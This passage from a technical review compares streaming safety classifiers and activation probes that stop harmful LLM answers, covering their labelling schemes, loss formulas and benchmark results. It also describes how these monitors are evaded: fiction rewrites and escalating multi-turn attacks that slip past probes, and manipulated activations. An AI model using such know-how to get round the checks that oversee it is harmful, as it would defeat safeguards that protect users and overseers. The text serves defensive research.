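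Under the resulting labels, only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in harmful answers to harmful prompts counted as harmful. Copying the final label to every part of an answer therefore exaggerates how much of it is harmful.

The rule is still crude. In "Open your neighbour's letterbox and take his bank statements", it would mark "Open" as harmful, although nothing up to that point is harmful. The label depends on the rest of the sentence, so SCM has to learn to predict how a sentence will end. Li and colleagues acknowledge that parts of speech can't capture every nuance of harm.

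They chose to label tokens by part of speech after trying two other rules. The first marked tokens that an uncensored model found much more likely than a safety-trained model did. The second marked the words GPT-4o-mini deleted when asked to make the answer harmless with as few deletions as possible. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter SCM on each set of labels gave an F1 of 89.9 for the likelihood rule, 92.8 for deletion and 97.9 for parts of speech. These scores measure how well SCM classified whole answers, so they show that the part-of-speech labels are useful for training, but not that they mark the right words.

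During training, SCM has two outputs. One gives each token a harmfulness score, and the other reads the last token and scores the whole answer. The loss has three parts:

L = α · L<sub>tok</sub> + (1 − α) · L<sub>hol</sub> + β · L<sub>logic</sub>.

L<sub>tok</sub> compares the token scores with the word labels, and L<sub>hol</sub> compares the whole-answer score with the answer's label. Both are binary cross-entropies. L<sub>logic</sub> connects the two outputs through the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If c<sub>hol</sub> is the whole-answer score and c<sub>tok</sub> is the highest token score,

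L<sub>logic</sub> = −log(1 − c<sub>hol</sub> + c<sub>hol</sub> · c<sub>tok</sub>).

| Whole-answer score | Highest token score | L<sub>logic</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The penalty is large only when SCM rates the answer harmful but rates none of its tokens harmful. Li and colleagues also want every token of a harmless answer to score as harmless, but this formula barely penalises SCM for rating tokens harmful in an answer it rates harmless (the last row), so only the word labels discourage that.

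Removing the term had the expected effect in two of the three model sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter SCM, recall on harmful answers fell from 97.2% to 92.4% while precision rose slightly, and the 0.5-billion version changed similarly. For the 1.5-billion version, both precision and recall fell, reducing F1 from 97.9 to 92.5.

After training, Li and colleagues discard the whole-answer output and use only the token scores. SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Harmful answers in FineHarm average a little over 400 words, so 18% is roughly the first 75 words.

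### Finding where the harm begins

Unlike SCM's labels, Qwen3Guard-Stream's cannot return to harmless when a harmful passage ends. Zhao and colleagues look for a single boundary token in each harmful answer and label everything before it safe. The boundary token and everything after it get the answer's original label, unsafe or controversial. This suits a classifier that judges prefixes, because an answer that has already given harmful instructions is still harmful even if it ends with a polite warning.

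They find the boundary automatically in two steps:

1. For each prefix, several language models write continuations, known as rollouts. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version that reads complete answers, classifies each completed answer. The prefix passes this step if at least 85% of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next, and decides whether the text so far is already unsafe.

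The first prefix to meet both conditions ends at the boundary token. Zhao and colleagues chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments. They added the second step because continuations can overstate the risk. Some language models readily produce harmful text after a harmful prompt, however the answer begins, so a harmless opening can have mostly harmful continuations.

Another way to locate the boundary is to write training answers in which its position is already known. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) does this for about 106,000 corrective examples. It records the position of the first harmful character and gives tokens near it extra weight in training. These labels are exact, but the answers are synthetic, and harm may begin more abruptly in them than in real answers.

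Yu and colleagues also concentrate on the transition, but they cut each training answer off at the ends of various sentences and label each resulting prefix safe, uncertain or unsafe. For harmful answers, they make more of these cuts around the first unsafe sentence, to teach their classifier, SentGuard, to flag an answer as soon as evidence of harm appears. They train SentGuard first on complete answers, then on a mixture in which prefixes count four times as much as complete answers.

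### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues use continuations differently. Their guard model, StreamGuard, built at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, predicts how harmful the answer is likely to become. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of an answer, y<sub>≤t</sub>, the value it tries to predict is

V*(x, y<sub>≤t</sub>) = E<sub>ỹ ~ q</sub>[O(x, y<sub>≤t</sub> + ỹ)].

Here ỹ is a possible continuation, q is the distribution that continuations are drawn from, and O is a judge that scores the completed answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The value is the average score over all possible continuations, weighted by how likely they are.

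No one can list every continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample, which is known as a Monte Carlo estimate. With M sampled continuations,

v̂<sub>t</sub> = (1/M) · Σ<sub>m=1…M</sub> O(x, y<sub>≤t</sub> + ỹ<sup>(m)</sup>).

StreamGuard uses M = 16 continuations, four from each of two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3Guard-8B judges them in strict mode. StreamGuard then learns to output v̂<sub>t</sub> at each selected token. The loss is the same binary cross-entropy as before, but the target can be any number from 0 to 1. At the last token, the target is the dataset's label.

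For example, suppose a user asks how to get back at a neighbour with a noisy dog, and a harmful answer in the training data reads "Wait until he has gone to work, and then pour paint over his car." Suppose also that the judge gives every continuation either 0 or 1. The labels might be:

| Answer so far | Harmful continuations, of 16 | Copied final label | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
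| "Wait" | 6 | 1 | Safe | 0.375 |
| "Wait until he has gone to work, and then" | 14 | 1 | Safe | 0.875 |
| The complete answer | – | 1 | Unsafe | 1 |

The labels differ most in the second row. Fourteen of 16 is 87.5%, so the prefix passes Qwen3Guard-Stream's first step. It fails the second because waiting for a neighbour to leave for work is not harmful in itself, so the prefix is labelled safe. StreamGuard's label is 0.875 because the answer will probably turn harmful. At the default threshold of 0.5, a StreamGuard model that had learned this label would stop the answer before it mentions paint.

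Copying the final label gives the same kind of estimate as StreamGuard's method with M = 1, because the answer in the dataset is one possible continuation of each of its prefixes. If half of all continuations are harmful, a single one gives a label of 0 or 1, which is always off by 0.5, while the average of 16 is typically off by about 0.125. A developer with enough training answers could get much of the same benefit without sampling, because the errors would average out across similar prefixes.

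### Should a product stop an answer before it turns harmful?

Even accurate forecasts can lead a product to stop harmless answers. A correct score of 0.875 means that one in eight such answers would have ended harmlessly, so a product that stops them all unfairly denies some users a harmless answer. A perfect boundary detector would never stop a harmless answer, but it could not stop a harmful one until the harm had begun.

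The delay matters more for some types of harm than for others. The first few words of a long set of dangerous instructions are of little use, so a boundary detector loses little by waiting. A slur or someone's home address does harm within a few tokens, so stopping early is more valuable.

The best evidence on the trade-off comes from an experiment by Kavumba and colleagues, who changed how they combined the 16 scores and kept the base model and training answers the same. They measured timing on 813 harmful answers, counting a flag as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. They measured false positives on harmless answers whose wording resembles that of harmful ones.

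| Label for each prefix | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Labeling a prefix with the lowest score among its sampled continuations comes closest to boundary detection, because the label is high only if every continuation is harmful. Switching from the lowest score to the average raised the on-time share by 10 percentage points and increased false positives only by about as much as they vary between training runs. Switching from the average to the highest raised the on-time share by only 2.5 more points and increased false positives by half. Some forecasting therefore seems worthwhile, but labeling a prefix by its worst continuation adds too many false positives for the small gain.

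The direct comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream is less informative because the two systems have different base models and training data. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the harmful answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. Of the harmful answers each system caught, StreamGuard flagged about 97% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 98%, so the comparison gives no sign that StreamGuard flagged them sooner.

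The timing test was unlikely to detect such a difference. In 91% of the answers, the harm begins in the first sentence, and the test gives the same score to a flag at that sentence's second token as to one at its last. A program that flagged every answer immediately would score 100% on timing. To measure how many tokens forecasting saves, researchers would need answers that turn harmful later, with the start of the harm marked more precisely.

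### Which models write and judge the continuations

A forecast depends on the models that write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B to write them, the resulting StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful answers on time, with 5.2% false positives. With only Qwen2.5 7B, it flagged 85.9% on time, with 4.4% false positives. One likely reason is that the Qwen model refused or changed course more often, which made risky prefixes look safer. Kavumba and colleagues warn against generating continuations with models that refuse too much.

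The mixture of four models gave the best overall F1 on harmful answers, 81.9, compared with 80.9 for Llama alone and 80.4 for Qwen alone. A mixture of two models with 32 continuations per prefix reached 81.1, so using more models seems to have helped more than sampling more continuations.

A product may need to check answers from a model other than these. If that model is well trained to refuse, it may safely finish an answer whose opening Llama 3 would usually continue harmfully, and StreamGuard will then overstate the risk. StreamGuard may understate the risk if a user's prompt gets around that training. A developer could reduce this error by sampling continuations from the product's own model, but would have to repeat the work whenever that model changed.

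StreamGuard can also inherit the judge's mistakes. If Qwen3Guard-8B wrongly treats frank medical advice about drugs as harmful, it will probably do so in all 16 continuations, so averaging its verdicts won't help. The dataset's label corrects the error only at the last token, by which time a product would have stopped the answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream has a similar weakness because a model from the same family classifies its continuations, though a second judge can overrule the resulting label when the prefix itself looks harmless. Agreement between the two streaming systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent systems would be.

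Sampling also takes a lot of computation. With 16 continuations for every prefix, a 300-token answer needs 4,800. Kavumba and colleagues found that labelling only the first token and then every eighth one cuts this to about 600, and StreamGuard's F1 was still 81.9. *NExT-Guard* (2026) avoids token labels altogether and instead tracks signals already present inside a trained model.

Developers can reuse the labels for guard models with other tokenizers, because each label is attached to a piece of text. Kavumba and colleagues built most of their labels with Llama 3's tokenizer and then trained Gemma and Qwen models on them. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters reached an F1 of 81.3 on answers, slightly above the 80.2 of a Llama model of about the same size. The Gemma model missed 3.5% of harmful answers, compared with 5.5% for the Llama model, but flagged 4.2% of them late, compared with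 1.6%. A smaller Gemma model, with 0.3 billion parameters, did worse, reaching an F1 of 75.3 and flagging 11.6% of the harmless test answers.

Kavumba and colleagues present this as an advantage over boundary labels, which they describe as tied to one tokenizer's token positions. The advantage is smaller than they suggest, because a developer can store a boundary as a character position, as Lenin and colleagues do, and convert it for any tokenizer.

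### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

Even with good labels for prefixes, a classifier may learn to rely on the prompt and ignore the answer. In the first dataset that Lenin and colleagues built for HaloGuard 2.0, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. A classifier can do well on such data by classifying the prompt and repeating that label at every token.

They tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A classifier that relied entirely on the prompt would give both answers the same verdict and get no pair right. One that guessed at random would get a quarter of the pairs right. A guard model they trained only on the first dataset got 13.9% of the pairs right. It often flagged safe answers at or near the first token, whether they were refusals or educational explanations.

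To correct this, they trained it further on the 106,000 examples with exact boundaries, about half of them safe. In half of the unsafe ones, the answer begins harmlessly and turns harmful later. They then averaged the weights of the original and retrained models. Across six test sets, F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%.

The same shortcut could inflate the results of other systems that read the prompt. On FineHarm, a classifier that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt and no others would be right 79% of the time. SCM does much better, so it must be using the answer as well. But some of its early stops may depend more on the prompt than on the first words of the answer.

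StreamGuard may be especially likely to miss unsafe answers to safe prompts, such as when an innocent question about pesticides gets an answer that drifts into instructions for making a poison. Its training data has no examples of this. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because only those had unsafe answers in their datasets. StreamGuard can still learn from refusals that an unsafe prompt can have a safe answer.

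## Can the generating model's own internal state be used to detect harm?

A guard model such as Qwen3Guard-Stream processes the conversation through its own layers, even though the generating model has already turned the same text into activations to produce each new token. A probe avoids this repeated work by using the generating model's activations, which leaves only a small calculation for each token.

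The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a simple classifier to each layer of a neural network to measure how well that layer's activations separated the categories. Because the goal was to understand the network, training the probes left its weights unchanged. Safety probes usually work the same way, so adding one doesn't alter the model's answers.

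### From activations to a score

A linear probe has one weight for each activation. If h<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token t, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probability of harm is

p<sub>t</sub> = σ(w · h<sub>t</sub> + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The total, called a logit, can be any number, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a probability. A logit of −3 gives 0.05, 0 gives 0.5 and 3 gives 0.95.

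For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on one layer has 4,097 parameters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates that a probe on all the layers of a 46-layer model has about 188,000 weights and needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a guard model with 4 billion parameters. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, with 0.6 billion parameters, is about 3,000 times the size of that probe.

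The probe can also score token 100 by the time token 101 exists, because the generating model processes token 100 in the same pass that produces token 101. A product that delays its output by one token (20 milliseconds in the running example) can therefore withhold the token that triggered the flag. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a separate classifier would need at least one more pass of its own. A probe also has no separate tokenizer to match to the generating model's, and the activations at each token already reflect the user's prompt.

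### Probes against small classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic studied how large a separate classifier must be to match a probe. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. As a middle option, they also retrained a copy of the generating model's last layer as a classifier that shared all the earlier layers with the original.

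The study tested three kinds of linear probe. One averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the average. The second scores every token, smooths the scores with a moving average and takes the highest value. The third adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the question's last token.

| Method | Extra computation | Detected about as well as |
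|---|---|---|
| Probe, whole-prompt average | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | A separate classifier costing between 2% and 9% |
| Probe, added question | 3% | A separate classifier costing between 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | A separate classifier costing 25% |

The figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are shares of the generating model's own computation. They are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. The researchers compared detection at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, using about 6,500 harmful prompts. Some of these used disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 came from red-teamers, people who try to get past a model's safeguards.

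Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one, so the shared layers had apparently already computed most of the information needed to detect harm. The single retrained layer detected more harm than the probes did, but it relies on an added question. To use it on a streamed answer, a product would have to run that question through the model again at every check. The moving-average probe avoids this extra computation, so it is the more natural choice for streaming, although this study tested only prompts.

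### Smoothing the scores

Averaging over the whole prompt worked badly because the harmless tokens in a long prompt outweigh a short harmful passage. Suppose harmful tokens have a logit of 5 and all others have −1. Twenty harmful tokens in a 100-token prompt give an average of 0.2, which is just over a threshold of 0. The same twenty in a 10,000-token prompt give an average of −0.99, so the probe misses them.

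A moving average forgets the distant past instead. If s<sub>t</sub> is the score at token t, Cunningham and colleagues compute

EMA<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 · s<sub>t</sub> + 0.5 · EMA<sub>t−1</sub>.

If scores have been running at 0.1 and one token jumps to 0.9, the average rises to 0.5. It then falls to 0.3 if the next token scores 0.1, or rises to 0.7 if the next token also scores 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, this probe triggers on two such spikes in a row but not on one. This is similar to debouncing, but it also depends on how high the scores are.

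Cunningham and colleagues smoothed scores only after training. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers built smoothing into the training of a probe that checks answers as the model writes them. They average the logits z over the latest M = 16 tokens:

z̄<sub>t</sub> = (1/M) · Σ<sub>k=0…M−1</sub> z<sub>t−k</sub>.

In use, they switch to a moving average like the one above, because it stores only one number between tokens. Smoothing delays detection. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when the harm begins, a 16-token average turns positive only at the ninth harmful token, after 180 milliseconds in the running example.

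Their training data has one label for each whole conversation. To keep that label from raising the scores of harmless openings, they weight the tokens by their own smoothed scores:

L = Σ<sub>t</sub> w<sub>t</sub> · L<sub>BCE</sub>(y, σ(z̄<sub>t</sub>)), where w<sub>t</sub> = exp(z̄<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>t′</sub> exp(z̄<sub>t′</sub>/τ).

L<sub>BCE</sub> is the binary cross-entropy from the previous section, y is the label, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If a harmful answer has smoothed logits of −3 in its first half and 3 in its second, the first half receives only 0.25% of the total weight, so the "harmful" label barely affects the harmless opening. If a harmless answer has 99 positions at −3 and one at 3, that one position receives 80% of the weight, and training strongly lowers its score. The method resembles the highest-score training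 that Sharma and colleagues used for the earlier classifier, but it can spread the correction across several high-scoring tokens.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. More attacks succeeded when the researchers removed either the smoothing or the weighting, and the most succeeded when they removed both.

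Two details make this result less impressive for streaming. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how much harmful text came out before the flag. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so biology students could be refused much more often than the 0.1% rate across all conversations.

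Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) raises another problem with the weighting. When training begins, the scores are close to random, so the tokens that receive the most weight are arbitrary. SingProbe, the company's own probe, starts with nearly equal weights and favours high scores only once the scores have spread apart. It reads three layers through a small attention block. Ant Group compared four training methods, using the same data, generating model and probe design for each:

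| Training method | F1, whole answers | AUC, individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| Kelp | 86.3 | 91.9 |
| SingProbe | 87.3 | 94.8 |

AUC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Weighting tokens by their scores clearly helped to locate the harm, while SingProbe's refinement helped only with whole answers. Kelp, an earlier Alibaba system, learns from whole-answer labels and tracks risk as a hidden state that changes during the answer. It was good at telling harmful answers from harmless ones but worse at locating the harm. Ant Group reproduced both rival methods itself, and their original developers might have got better results.

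### What broke at Google

A probe can do well on text like its training data and fail on other text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These were mostly code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

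| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
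| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

Averaging over the whole prompt failed almost completely, for the reason shown in the dilution example. The moving-average probe detected the long attacks but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. It uses the highest value anywhere in the text, and a long discussion of hacking has many places where a high value can occur.

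An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. Running it on a stream takes little compute, because it only updates a running weighted sum and a running total of the weights. But it still averages over every token, so a million small weights can outweigh a few large ones. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by computing a separate weighted average for every window of 10 tokens and taking the highest. They also tried training on long prompts, which worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the training hardware's memory.

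Even the windowed probe had trouble with disguised attacks. It missed 26% of those that began innocently and escalated over several turns, and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text itself, missed 14% and 21%. Part of the difference may come from the probe's threshold, since Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

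Google nevertheless used these findings when it put probes into production versions of Gemini. The windowed probe's overall weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs produced one that did about as well as the windowed probe, also by relying on the highest-scoring tokens.

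Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a probe can stop an answer partway through. But long answers pose the same problem as long prompts, especially when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Giving the probe a memory

Smoothing combines scores after the probe has reduced each token's activations to a single number. PGuard, a system from Alibaba, can combine the activations themselves, so that more information carries over from one token to the next. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, describe the steps as follows:

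1. PGuard copies the activations entering three of the generating model's layers, for example layers 20, 24 and 28 of Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers chose these by first training on a larger set of layers and seeing which ones received the most weight.
2. It calculates a weight for each of the three layers, separately at every token, and mixes their activations accordingly.
3. It classifies the mixture, with or without a memory of earlier tokens. The result is a probability for each of 29 types of harm, each with its own threshold.

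PGuard computes its layer weights using a learned list of numbers w<sub>g</sub>. At token t, layer i gets the score s<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>g</sub> · h<sub>t</sub><sup>(i)</sup>, and softmax turns the three scores into weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are recomputed at each token, so a different layer might get the most weight at the next one. Anthropic's probe did worse the fewer layers it used, so PGuard may perform worse by using only three, though its more elaborate classifier could make up for that.

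PGuard has three variants. The stateless variant classifies each token's mixture separately, but it still has some context because the generating model's activations at any token reflect the earlier text.

The moving-average variant keeps several running averages of the activations from each layer:

m<sub>t</sub> = α · h<sub>t</sub> + (1 − α) · m<sub>t−1</sub>, where α = 1 − e<sup>−1/λ</sup>.

The constant λ sets how far back each average reaches. With λ = 10, each new token contributes about 10% of the average, and with λ = 100, about 1%. A small attention step then weights each average for the current token.

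The recurrent variant uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory c that it updates at every token:

c<sub>t</sub> = (1 − u<sub>t</sub>) · c<sub>t−1</sub> + u<sub>t</sub> · ĉ<sub>t</sub>.

Here ĉ<sub>t</sub> is the proposed new content and u<sub>t</sub> is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each part of the memory is replaced. The network calculates u<sub>t</sub> from the current token and the existing memory, so it can learn to keep a warning sign for hundreds of tokens, whereas a moving average reduces the weight of older tokens at a fixed rate. The memory starts with a summary of the user's prompt.

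Lin and colleagues train their classifier with labels for segments of a text. They apply each label only at selected positions near the end of its segment, when the classifier has processed nearly all of it. This locates harm more precisely than one label for the whole answer and, unlike Li and colleagues' word labels, doesn't require the classifier to predict how a sentence will end.

Both kinds of memory improved the classification of answers. The table shows the average F1 on eight sets of text answers.

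| Generating model | Stateless | Moving average | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5 | 85.8 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 81.2 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 81.9 | 83.9 | 85.7 |

Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 83.0 on the same sets but uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model, while PGuard slows the generating model by only a few percent.

Memory helped much less with prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the average F1 for general harmful prompts only from 82.2 to 83.6. On prompts about cyberattacks and weapons, the stateless variant scored highest of the three, at 83.3 compared with 78.9 for the recurrent one. PGuard judges a prompt at its end, when the generating model's internal state already combines information from the whole prompt, so memory may add little.

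Memory also made the verdicts steadier. Lin and colleagues searched samples that PGuard had flagged for runs of at least 50 tokens with scores above 0.5. About 93% of the samples had such a run with the moving average, compared with 60% to 69% with the stateless variant. An operator using memory could therefore require several unsafe verdicts in a row and lose few detections. Memory can prolong a mistake as easily as a correct verdict, but false alarms also fell. On Qwen3.5-9B, the stateless variant flagged 6.4% of the answers in two tests for wrongful blocking, and the variants with memory flagged 4.2% and 4.4%.

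Of the harmful answers PGuard caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of their tokens. This figure may overstate how quickly the probe detects harm in general. Ant Group notes that harm begins early in most test sets, and the probe might also be classifying the prompt rather than the answer.

Ant Group built a test with 210 manually checked examples to separate these explanations. The examples include safe refusals of harmful requests and harmful answers that begin with harmless background. SingProbe's AUC for individual tokens was 96.0 on this test, compared with 86.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. Activations can evidently be used to detect where harm begins, at least when the training data contains both safe and harmful answers to the same prompts, as SingProbe's does. Lin and colleagues did not run PGuard on this test.

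### Finding features without token labels

*NExT-Guard* is designed to detect harm without a trained probe. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as violence or theft. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for several open models, so a developer may not have to train one.

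To find the useful features, the developer runs complete texts labelled safe or unsafe through the model and records each feature's highest activation in each text. Feature j then gets the score

s<sub>j</sub> = (μ<sub>unsafe</sub> − μ<sub>safe</sub>) / (σ<sub>unsafe</sub> + σ<sub>safe</sub>),

where μ is the mean of those highest activations and σ their standard deviation. A feature that averages 4 in unsafe texts and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, scores 2. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 best features. At each token, it multiplies their activations by their scores, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold. Nobody has to mark where the harm begins, though the method does need labels for whole texts.

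The main version reads the activations of a guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, so it still requires a second model. In an experiment on plain Qwen3-8B, F1 was between 80 and 85 with features from the middle or late layers, and about 20 points lower with features from an early layer. This suggests that an ordinary generating model also has usable features for detecting harm.

The main version of NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on answers, compared with 75.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. When Lin and colleagues tested NExT-Guard on Qwen3-8B, it averaged 63.4. Most of the drop came from test sets that the original evaluation had not included, and it still averaged about 78 on the three sets with the same names in both papers. On XSTest, which contains many harmless requests that sound dangerous, it scored 17.9 and flagged 58% of the harmless answers. Its features seem to detect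 dangerous subjects more reliably than actual harm.

Lin and colleagues had to choose NExT-Guard's thresholds themselves because no official settings were available, and a poor choice could have lowered its score. NExT-Guard's original lead is also open to doubt because it depended entirely on one test set, SafeRLHF. On the other two, Qwen3Guard-Stream was slightly ahead, averaging 82.7 to NExT-Guard's 82.1. On SafeRLHF, Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 61.7 in the original evaluation but 93.0 in Lin and colleagues' tests, so the two groups can't have used the set in the same way. Training on labelled segments currently looks like the safer choice.

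### Access, upkeep and hidden harm

Only whoever runs the generating model can read its activations. A company that buys answers from a supplier receives only text, so it has to use a separate guard model or accept whatever probe the supplier provides. A company that runs its own model still needs serving software that can pass activations to a probe without slowing everything else. Alibaba has connected PGuard to SGLang, a widely used serving engine, and Ant Group has connected SingProbe to SGLang and another engine, vLLM. These integrations help companies that run open models.

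Each model also needs its own probe, because the same position in the list of activations means different things in different models. According to Lin and colleagues, PGuard needs newly chosen layers and retraining even for another model in the same family. Developers are trying to make this adaptation routine. Lin and colleagues used one training recipe for four models, and Ant Group has released versions of SingProbe for 29. Training takes fairly little compute because the generating model stays frozen, but someone still has to set and test the thresholds. On Qwen3.5-9B alone, PGuard's threshold for answers about hacking is 49% in the stateless variant and 20% in the recurrent one. A company that replaces its generating model every few months may prefer a guard model that reads text and needs no retraining.

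Harm is hardest to detect when the text leaves no clear trace in the activations. Lin and colleagues suggest elaborate role-play and fiction as possible examples. The stories that got past Google's probe fit that suggestion, although Gemini 2.5 Flash missed many of them too. Cunningham and colleagues add that a probe may be easier to attack than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack. A prompt that manipulates the model could distort the activations the probe depends on. Their red-team examples can't show whether probes are easier to attack, because the red-teamers had been attacking other models with other defences.

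Developers respond by combining probes with classifiers that read the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less on attacks than scores from two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's logit with the small classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. In production, Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* use a probe to screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. An attack that produces ordinary-looking activations would therefore never reach the larger classifier, which might have recognised it.

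## How small and how shallow can a separate guard model be?

Developers who can't read the generating model's activations, or don't want their safety check to depend on them, need a separate guard model. Guard models range from about 22 million parameters to tens of billions. Their speed depends mainly on their size, how much text they process, and whether they generate the verdict as text.

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. A guard with 0.4 billion parameters needs about 240 billion operations to process a 300-token answer, and one with 8 billion needs about 4.8 trillion. Each guard processes all 300 tokens in parallel, so on a fast chip the larger one takes longer, but usually not 20 times as long.

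Generating text is slower than reading it because each generated token needs its own pass through the model. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, compared three 4-billion-parameter guards on the same texts. A guard that generated a two-token label took a third longer than one that generated no text and classified the input from its activations. Qwen3Guard-Gen, whose three-line verdict averages 13 tokens, took more than five times as long. Many well-known guards, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, also generate their labels, and *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives this as one reason they are slower than small classifiers.

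### Encoders and generative guards

A generative guard writes its verdict. The main alternative is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs only scores. Each token's activations in an encoder depend on the words after it as well as those before it, so in "How to kill a computer process", the activations for "kill" reflect the word "process".

LeanGuard is an encoder with 395 million parameters, which Na (2026) built on ModernBERT-large in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. In a single pass, it classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the answer complies with it, and whether the answer is harmful. It first condenses the activations for the whole text into one list of numbers, h. For each classification k, it then multiplies h by a trained matrix W<sub>k</sub> to get one score per possible label, and picks the label with the highest score.

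Operators usually have to retrain an encoder to enforce a new policy, but with a generative guard such as Qwen3Guard-Gen, they can at least try out a new rule by editing the guard's instructions.

Encoders are a poor fit for token-by-token checking because they can't use caching and must reprocess the whole answer at each check. On a 320-token answer, an encoder with only 0.4 billion parameters would need about eight times as much computation as a streaming guard with 8 billion parameters that processes each token once. If the encoder checked only every 32 tokens, it would need just over a quarter as much computation as the streaming guard.

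Computation is a bigger obstacle than accuracy to running an encoder on every prefix of an answer. When Li and colleagues ran four classifiers this way, the encoder's F1 fell the least. An encoder is therefore a good choice for prompts, which it reads once, and for finished chunks of an answer.

Most encoders also have a maximum input length. LeanGuard matched a much larger guard while reading at most 512 tokens, but Na points out that most public test texts are short or have the decisive content near the start. A guard with this limit would miss harmful content that began at token 600 of an answer unless the product split the answer into chunks.

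### What small guards can and can't do

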